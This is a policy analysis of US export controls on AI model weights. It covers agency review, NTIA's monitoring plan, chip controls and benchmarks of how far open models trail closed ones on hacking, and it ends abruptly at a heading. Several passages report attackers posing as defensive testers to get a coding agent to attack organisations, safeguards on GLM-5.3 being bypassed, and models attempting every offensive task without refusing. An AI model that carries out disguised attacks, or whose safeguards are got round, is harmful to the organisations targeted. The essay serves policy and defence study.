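Congress gave the President the main powers under the Export Control Reform Act, but it designed the FTC and the EEOC as commissions partly independent of the White House. Until recently, a President could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over a policy disagreement. A White House official might reasonably have hesitated to show secret plans to a commissioner who did not have to follow the President's decision.

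The Supreme Court largely removed this objection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove the heads of such agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The President now has much the same control over the FTC as over the Commerce Department.

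The ruling also makes the FTC's advice less valuable as a check. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that the case began when Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March 2025, saying their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". A chairman who could be dismissed the same way may hesitate to tell the White House that a control would protect a favoured company. Ferguson himself said in September that Trump would set federal AI policy. Still, the FTC's knowledge could be useful, as the Defense and State departments' is, although the President can dismiss their secretaries too.

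A more practical difficulty is that the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that applies for a licence has to tell BIS a great deal about its model, and it may say less if it thinks the FTC could use the information against it. BIS could reduce the problem by sending the FTC only what it needs to judge the effect on competition and barring the FTC's reviewers from passing the file to investigators.

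### Public comment

Commerce could instead publish a proposed control and let everyone respond, as the 2024 signers also asked. NTIA sought public input for its *Open Model Weights Report*, which drew much of its evidence from the 332 comments and two public events that followed. Start-ups, cancer researchers and civil-rights groups can describe their own needs better than an official can, and the NSF could submit a comment like anyone else.

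For a general rule on weights, this would probably achieve most of what the signers wanted, but it has two weaknesses. First, commenters cannot see classified evidence or a company's confidential plans, so they may have to guess at the danger they are disputing. An FTC economist with a clearance could read the evidence and say whether a narrower control would address the danger. Second, courts can rarely review how Commerce makes export rules, so Commerce can disregard an inconvenient comment. It can also ignore another agency, but that agency can complain to the White House.

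The public cannot comment on a confidential letter to one company. The four House members who questioned the Anthropic order asked who had assessed the risk and by what standard, and Anthropic's chief executive had asked for third-party assessments before the government blocks a model. Commerce could meet these requests for scientific evidence and a regular procedure without involving the FTC or the EEOC. But it would still need someone to tell it how a control on open weights would affect the people in the United States who use them.

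## The case against export controls on published weights

Many defenders of open models oppose any export controls on published weights, regardless of which agencies would review them. They think whether to have such controls is the more basic question, and their main objection is that a developer cannot publish a file in only one country.

Someone can hold this view and still ask for a wider review in case the government imposes controls anyway. Mozilla and EleutherAI signed the 2024 letter to Raimondo, and in July 2026 they joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many of the signers have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models. According to Anthropic, the signers were responding to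 reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban is not an export control, but most of the signers' reasons apply to both. The word "premature" also leaves room for restrictions later.

### Publishing to every country at once

An ordinary export licence names a buyer, so BIS can let a company sell a milling machine to one factory in Turkey, refuse a sale to another, and ask for yearly reports on how the first factory uses the machine. When model weights are on a public website, a student in Ohio, a hospital in Nairobi and an army laboratory in China can all download them from the same link, and the developer doesn't know which of them has done so.

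Suppose BIS narrowed the published exclusion and required a licence to send powerful open weights to China but nowhere else. The developer could block Chinese internet addresses, but anyone could get around the block with a VPN. It could ask for passports, but the deemed-export rule means it would have to ask people inside the United States too, in case any of them were Chinese citizens on visas. It would also have to forbid recipients from passing the file on, since one copy posted elsewhere would make the checks pointless.

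Weights are no longer open if people can get them only by showing a passport and promising not to share them. A licence requirement for one country therefore effectively bans publication everywhere, including in the United States. An article in Just Security objects that export controls would force developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

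The license requirement would give BIS a veto over publication, which is slightly weaker than a ban because BIS could license publication to the whole world. A developer that BIS turned down could still share the weights privately with, say, an American bank under a contract. But a ten-person company or a local fair-housing group could no longer download the model without permission, and these users are the least likely to get a contract.

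All this limits what extra reviewers could achieve. When departments disagree about a shipment of chips, they can compromise on a smaller number, a different buyer or regular inspections. They have much less to bargain over when a developer wants to publish weights, because no condition binds a stranger who downloads the file. A larger group might make a better-informed decision, but it would still have to either allow publication or block it.

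### NTIA's advice to wait

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. The order called these models "dual-use foundation models", which roughly meant general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report and published it in July 2024.

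NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options: restrict the weights, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or leave open models alone and perhaps promote them. It lists several benefits of openness, including cheaper access for small businesses, academic research that builds on earlier work, and outsiders' ability to check a model for bias and security flaws. It also says restrictions could drive investment and talent abroad.

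The risks they listed were also serious. A model trained on biological data might make it easier to design a biological weapon. Hostile governments could build on American models to speed up their own research. People were already using open image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented.

NTIA's *Recommendations* favoured monitoring. Officials found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. They admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks properly, so they proposed a three-step plan.

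Officials would first collect evidence. For each risk, they would choose an indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. They would especially watch closed models, because what the best closed models can do today is a good guide to what open ones will do later. If the risk were ransomware written by amateurs, for instance, the indicator might be how often a closed model could break into a standard test network without help.

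In the second step, officials compare the indicators with the thresholds. They also track how long open models take to match a new ability in the leading closed models. NTIA called this period the "policymaking runway" because it is roughly how long the government has to act before anyone can download a model with that ability.

The third step is to respond once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Responses range from better filters for fraudulent emails to requiring developers to offer a model only through their own servers, or even banning its distribution completely. NTIA mentioned export-control law as one possible basis for such limits but did not examine the legal question in detail.

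NTIA was wary of defining dangerous models by a single number. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, though only the 70B model was large enough to meet the order's definition. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million weights, so a size threshold would miss them.

NTIA also recommended consulting social scientists and legal experts, including civil-rights scholars, and keeping agencies in close contact. Its advice not to restrict weights yet therefore did not imply that a small group should make the decisions.

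### Since July 2024

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the study in January 2025. The new administration was at first even friendlier to open models than NTIA had been. In August, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

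By July 2026 officials were more worried about open models, at least Chinese ones. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A listing would make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to buy chips, but it would not by itself stop an American from downloading the laboratory's weights.

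NTIA's finding about the evidence is also out of date, because it was based on the models of 2024. Two years later, Commerce thought a closed model's hacking abilities were dangerous enough to cut off every foreign user. Under NTIA's plan, that kind of discovery should prompt a close look at the open models likely to follow. There may be little time for this, since Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. People who quote NTIA today as having found no case for restrictions are relying on the most outdated part of its work, while its plan for watching closed models has held up much better.

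### Controls on chips and rented computing

People who oppose export controls on published weights often support them on something else. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many people have to pass through and a government can watch. Published weights make a poor chokepoint because anyone with a copy can make another. Controls work better on advanced chips, since only a few companies make them, a laboratory needs thousands, and each has to be physically shipped.

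Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has never supported a ban on open weights and wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment instead. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will train a more powerful model than any American one and use it for war or repression. Such a government could keep its model secret, so a rule about published weights would not help, but denying it chips might. Amodei thinks chip controls would also indirectly reduce the danger from open models trained where American law does not apply.

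He acknowledges that smuggling is rampant. Laboratories can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites reports that companies tied to China and other adversaries had accessed restricted chips through cloud services. The Commerce rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres is meant to make this harder.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out. If controls leave a Chinese laboratory with a quarter of an American rival's computing power, and new methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, the laboratory can train a model as good as the rival's present one after two years. But the rival will have used the same methods to train better models, so the laboratory may still be about two years behind.

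Export controls would help more in a military race, where being two years behind matters, than against a model that is dangerous no matter how good other models are. If a model can help an amateur make a virus, the controls only delay the danger.

Distillation weakens chip controls further because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. Amodei wants the government to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. The signers of the July letter warn against sweeping restrictions, because developers also use the technique for ordinary improvements and testing. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That goes too far, since Amodei calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. But Anthropic sells closed models, and a crackdown would hurt some of its competitors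 that release open ones.

Chip controls also do nothing about an American company that trains a dangerous model in Texas and posts the weights.

### Duties on companies that host models

Most people who use an open model get it through a company, either by downloading it from a site such as Hugging Face or by paying a cloud company to run it. The government could impose legal obligations on either kind of company.

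NTIA suggested that the government could require download sites to remove restricted weights, or to offer them only in certain cases. This would stop many casual users, but a determined one could still get a copy from a foreign site or from somebody who already had it. A law-abiding developer that found no American site willing to carry its model would also again face something close to a publication ban, so this option shares much of the problem it is meant to avoid.

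A cloud company could be more useful, because it knows who pays for the computing and can close the account of someone who is attacking a hospital's network. The Biden administration proposed rules that would have made cloud companies report on foreign customers, but never finished them. Such rules leave the weights free for everyone to download and affect only people who need someone else's computers to run them. Fewer people will need those computers as models become more efficient. Hedlin notes that some open models already run on personal devices, where no company monitors their use.

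Lawfare reports that the 2026 debate extended to making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would be a cruder rule, since it would make a company liable for serving a harmless Chinese translation model without restricting dangerous American models.

### Rules on harmful uses

The government could also restrict harmful uses instead of the model itself, as the signers of the 2024 letter preferred. Rules against harmful uses cover small models that an export control would probably miss. NTIA noted, for example, that the image models used to make child sexual abuse material had fewer than 10 billion weights. Such rules also don't burden the great majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

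Some rules on use can prevent harm as well as punish it. NTIA suggested that if a model can explain how to make a dangerous object, the government could restrict the physical materials. Someone with instructions for a virus still needs equipment and biological supplies, and sellers can ask how the buyer will use them. Email companies can improve their fraud filters, and software companies can make their products harder to attack.

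This approach works best when each harm is fairly small and the police can find the culprit. A prosecution after a pandemic would come too late. Amodei worries that attackers may have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might let them turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. He therefore disputes the July signers' claim that wide access to powerful models helps defenders. That claim may well be wrong about viruses but right about software. The signers were thinking mostly of computer security, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and repair it.

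### Duties on developers, open or closed

Amodei's third proposal is mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models before release. Officials or outside testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaved in ways its developer did not intend. He would use the results to judge whether an open model was riskier than a closed one. The tests would be fully effective only if Chinese developers also took part. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China would suffer from them too.

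Such a duty would apply to a dangerous model whether or not its developer published the weights. Closed models need to be covered because users can get around their safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and thieves can steal their weights.

But the same testing rule would restrict open developers more. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, a closed developer could add filters, monitor its users and release the model anyway. An open developer could train the model to refuse, but a user could remove that training. The developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself or keep the weights private. If it had to keep them private, the rule would amount to a publication ban for that model, though it would still be narrower than an export control on all powerful open weights because it would depend on what testers had found.

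The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. If developers had to pay for a test before publishing weights, a hypothetical price of $2 million would be a small expense for Google but might end a start-up's plans to publish. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests.

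NTIA also described a milder requirement, staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights only after some months without serious trouble. This would catch some dangers, but the hosted version has safeguards that users can remove from the published one. A trial period without serious trouble would therefore be weak evidence of safety unless testers had also tried the model without those safeguards.

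### Replies in favour of a narrow control

One can agree that an export control on open weights is a publication ban and still want one for a few models.

NTIA's officials correctly warned that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not restrict their weights too. An American restriction can still help by delaying the harm. Suppose an American laboratory is about to publish a model that can break into hospital networks, and a foreign laboratory would publish an equally good one six months later. Stopping the American release gives software companies six months to use a closed copy of the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Six months would help much less against a new virus, for which a vaccine might take years.

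The government could limit the ban to American models that are more dangerous than any open model already available. The Diffusion Rule used a similar comparison to exempt weaker closed models. Because most capable open models are now Chinese, this ban would probably cover few American releases. It would start to matter if an American developer took the lead. Hedlin wants the government to encourage that outcome, though he also wants the models to be safer.

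A second reply is that the first release of a dangerous ability adds a great deal of risk, while a release of the same ability a month later adds little because people can already download it. NTIA accepted that nobody may be able to remove an ability from open models once it has appeared in one, and that restrictions work best before then. The first release also gives foreign developers a model to build on. They can train their own models on its answers without limit, since they run it themselves and nobody can close their account.

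This is a strong objection to waiting until an open model has caused visible harm. It is weaker against NTIA's plan, which relies on closed models for early warning. But with only a few months' warning, officials would need the tests, the threshold and the legal power ready in advance. BIS took eighteen months just to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would.

If officials want the power to stop a publication, they might be better off asking Congress for it. Export-control law lets Commerce act with little public comment or court review, partly because its decisions mainly concern foreign trade. That reason does not apply to stopping Americans from sharing a file with one another, which may also raise First Amendment problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that any licensing system should include free-speech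 protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress could write the standard into the statute and let a developer challenge a refusal in court. It would also have to say who applies the standard. Nobody can attach conditions to a published file, so whoever decides can only allow or refuse publication, and will need to know what Americans would lose from a refusal.

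## Would controls on weights keep capabilities from rivals?

Officials who refuse to let a developer publish or export weights need some assurance that the refusal will hinder rivals abroad. Refusal might deny a rival a capability, delay it, or make it more expensive. Denial is realistic only if nobody else can train a comparable model. A delay is useful if someone uses the time. A higher price can stop a small criminal group but seldom a government.

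The effect of controls on weights depends on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable item from suppliers outside the country that imposes the control. If BIS restricts an American milling machine, a foreign competitor may be able to build only fifty a year, so the control still causes a shortage. A control on model weights causes no shortage once one foreign developer publishes a comparable file, because anyone can copy it.

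### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were published. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows every day until a better open model is released, estimates made on a release date understate the usual lag.

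On 3 December, the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Controlling Ergo's weights would have kept very little from a Chinese laboratory that could already download a better model for free.

Using its own index of general ability, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models of 2026 had lagged behind closed models by four months on average, a gap similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the general gap had not closed since then. The gap also varies by skill, and open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

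Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend as much on the choice of test as on the choice of skill. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, estimated the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores better than it would on unfamiliar work. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the usual estimates understate how far behind open models are.

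Hacking ability matters more for export controls than general ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it. The four-to-seven-month estimate that Hedlin cites comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open models with older closed ones on the same tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short problems, ranging from some a data analyst might solve to others that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

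AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and estimated a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Both estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the best unreleased American weights are probably further ahead than any of these figures suggest.

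### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 as a hosted model and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and the American testing centre CAISI examined it in between and published their results on 23 July. This is roughly what NTIA recommended two years earlier, but the two governments could only warn people about the release because neither could stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights.

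The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first is ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must build an attack that uses it. The model earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading memory it should not be able to read. The last and most serious step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

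The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack takes 32 steps, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
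| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

The closed models' average score comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, previously the best open model, had scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network.

The zero in the second row is the best evidence for controls. In July 2026 the leading American models could often take over a browser when given a flaw, and the best open model did not succeed once. As far as the testers knew, nobody outside the United States was offering a model with that ability as a free download. If an American laboratory had been about to publish such a model's weights, blocking the release would have kept that ability from rivals.

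The last row is less reassuring. If each attempt on a weakly defended network has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90 percent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9^22). Ten attempts are too few to establish the real rate, and a company with working alarms would probably notice long before the twenty-second attempt. But an average of 17 steps out of 32 makes K3 look further from a successful attack than it was.

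The testers gave several other caveats. They switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do, so an ordinary customer would get much less from those models. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so K3's overall score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

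Other tests found K3 more capable. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own computers, and its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes strong results on short technical tasks, including some browser attacks. K3 was particularly good at adapting published attack techniques to turn partial access into a complete break-in. That would be enough for many criminals. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

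### What later releases changed

K3's poor result on ExploitBench was soon out of date. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have helped much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also quote CAISI as finding GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking at the time.

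Moonshot took a more drastic step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released version still solved far more than K3, which had solved only 33.3 percent. Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, so better general programming skill probably made up for most of the missing material. Someone with the weights could also restore some of that material through further training.

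By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks. A hacker who found K3.1 Pro slightly too weak could use DeepSeek's model instead. Restraint by one developer, like a control by one country, doesn't keep a capability from people who can get it elsewhere.

AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger security. On 8 December it reported that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences are too small to show that either model is better. The networks again had no human defenders, and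 K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task.

In June, Commerce barred every foreigner from using two models, one of which was Mythos 5. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. Even if Commerce had kept its order in force, by November anyone could have downloaded a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

The best closed models had improved by then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's hardest network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while both have become more capable. This supports a control meant to preserve a lead of several months over a rival state, but not one meant to keep a particular hacking ability from criminals for long.

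The absence of American weights has not made hacking expensive either. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost AISI about $42. In the July tests, one long run against a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Very large models need a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips. But users can rent such chips by the hour, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within about a year.

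### Theft

A rival that steals an American laboratory's weights closes the gap immediately, and may get a model the laboratory has not released. None of the gap estimates would reflect the theft, because a government that had stolen weights would have little reason to publish them.

A licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, but it can help indirectly if BIS attaches security conditions to licences, as it did with its storage rules in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could bar a company from keeping copies of its weights in foreign data centres with weak security, or require it to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying the file takes more than nine days, which gives security staff a much better chance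 of noticing.

These conditions would cover only companies that want to export. A laboratory needs no licence to keep all its weights in Virginia, however badly it guards them. Deemed-export rules could limit which foreign employees see the weights, but they do nothing about an American employee who takes a bribe. If theft is the main worry, Congress would do better to set security standards directly for all powerful weights.

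### Hosted access and distillation

A rival may not need a model's weights to use its capabilities. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The group told the model that the work was defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that the group broke into a small number of its targets. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a licence requirement for weights would not have applied. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see what its customers were doing.

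Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also doesn't require a transfer of weights. A licence requirement for weights limits distillation only when it prevents their publication, because anyone who has open weights can query the model without limit. For hosted models, the government would have to restrict access to the models, as Commerce did in June, and a foreign laboratory could still buy access through an American front company.

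How much this matters depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is hard to tell from outside. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense, because American companies block many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their models' answers would see few examples of it.

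Moonshot denies copying. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that the company attributes K3's improvement to original work on the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation and the NSA, CISA and the FBI had acted against it. Neither point rules out copying, because a company can train an original architecture on answers from another company's model, and Moonshot may have collected those answers before the defences went up. The jump in hacking ability between K3 and K3.1 Pro is better evidence for Moonshot, since exploits are among the answers that American companies try hardest to block.

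Controls on hosted access and better detection could lengthen the gap if distillation explains much of the progress, but would mostly inconvenience ordinary foreign customers if it explains little. A licence requirement for closed weights has no effect in either case.

### Independent training

A foreign laboratory that trains its own model from scratch doesn't need American weights. Z.ai's founders and their colleagues at Tsinghua University published the first GLM model in March 2021 and a version with 130 billion weights in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this long experience as the simplest explanation for how the company keeps up.

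The Diffusion Rule covered some foreign weights, but this would probably have made little difference, because a company in Beijing that publishes its weights on a Chinese website is unlikely to seek BIS's permission. China could restrict such releases itself, and has proposed export controls on some AI technology. The United States can slow independent training by rivals only by restricting their access to chips and other equipment.

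Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This sevenfold advantage yields a lead of only a few months, partly because followers know which methods worked and can skip the failed experiments. Some followers may also have more computing power than these figures suggest. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have.

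### A worked example

Suppose an American laboratory wants to publish a model that can exploit 10,000 flaws in common software. BIS refuses, so the laboratory offers a hosted version to the companies that maintain the software. Each month they get rid of a fraction *r* of the remaining flaws, and a flaw counts as gone only when users have installed the fix. After *g* months a foreign laboratory publishes an equally good model. The number of flaws left at that point is:

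10,000 × (1 − r)^g

If the companies fix 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month and the foreign model takes five months to appear, about 3,300 flaws are left for attackers to use. If the American laboratory had published immediately, attackers would have started with all 10,000. If repairs continue at the same rate afterwards, refusing to publish reduces total exposure (the number of flaws multiplied by the months attackers can use them) by 67 percent. The table gives the reduction for other cases.

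| Flaws removed each month | Foreign model after 3 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| 20 percent | 49% | 67% | 79% |
| 50 percent | 88% | 97% | 99% |

If defenders do nothing with the time the refusal gives them, it only postpones the harm. For slow defenders, raising the repair rate from 5 to 20 percent while the gap stays at three months helps more than lengthening the gap to seven months. BIS has little control over either, because the foreign laboratory largely determines the gap, and software companies and their customers determine the repair rate.

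Defenders have also gained a head start without an export control. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own. The head start may have been longer than those four months, because Barry's estimate of the lag behind closed models puts GLM-5.3 level with models from before Mythos Preview.

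Defenders who find a flaw must still fix it and deliver the fix to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a user opened a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. Defenders who publish fixes before delivering them can therefore help attackers during the extra months that a control is meant to provide.

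The example also assumes that attackers have no comparable model until the foreign release. Suppose instead that a hostile intelligence service already has one. If the chosen companies remove 5 percent of flaws a month, and the much larger group of defenders who could use a published model would remove 20 percent, then withholding the weights for five months increases total exposure to that service by about two-thirds, because the flaws stay open longer.

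Small organisations use open models for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same defensive systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The objection seems right for hospitals, which mostly wait for suppliers to send fixes, but it is less convincing for the programmers who write those fixes, many of whom would not be on a laboratory's list of chosen partners.

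### Which weights a licence could protect

The case for requiring a licence is stronger for closed weights than for open ones. The best closed models have stayed ahead of open ones in every comparison of hacking ability that AISI has published, and a company that sold a foreign buyer a copy would give away the whole lead. But companies already guard these weights for commercial reasons, so licensing would mainly affect copies in foreign data centres and the occasional sale to a foreign government.

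The value of controlling open weights depends on how the model compares with foreign ones. As of December 2026, BIS would gain almost nothing by stopping the release of an American model that is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at anything dangerous. It could gain several months by stopping one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, provided that defenders had access to the model in the meantime. Officials would have to compare models on each dangerous ability, because a model with an average overall score may be unusually good at hacking or biology.

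They would also have to repeat the comparison often. According to Martin's account of AISI's December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. A refusal that made sense in December 2026 could be pointless by summer 2027. If so, BIS would need to lift it without waiting for the developer to reapply.

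## What controls would cost science and free expression

A control on weights that delays a foreign laboratory by a few months also restricts researchers in the United States for those months, and for longer if BIS is slow to lift it. It raises a constitutional question too, because the government would stop people from publishing weights, and American courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

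### How a control would reach a university laboratory

Imagine a computer science professor with five doctoral students, including one from China and one from India, and a co-author in Toronto. They download a powerful open model and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. Every hour the computer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, to a server the whole group uses. At the end they publish a paper and the final weights so that other laboratories can repeat the work.

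Nobody in the group needs a licence for this today, because the original weights fall under the published exclusion. Suppose BIS removed that exclusion for powerful weights, as it did for files for printing firearms, and required licences for every country. The Chinese and Indian students would each need a licence before they could open the model. The professor would probably need one to send a checkpoint to Toronto, since a retrained model keeps most of the original's abilities. The group would need permission to publish the final weights, and a laboratory repeating the experiment would go through the same process for its own staff.

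A licence review can take 90 days, as long as a summer research visit. A professor could avoid the paperwork by giving a project only to Americans. Foreign students would then miss out even if BIS would have approved them.

A control on closed weights would affect far fewer academics, because developers rarely share them. It would mostly affect companies' own foreign researchers and the occasional university that borrows a model under a confidentiality agreement.

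### The 1985 policy on fundamental research

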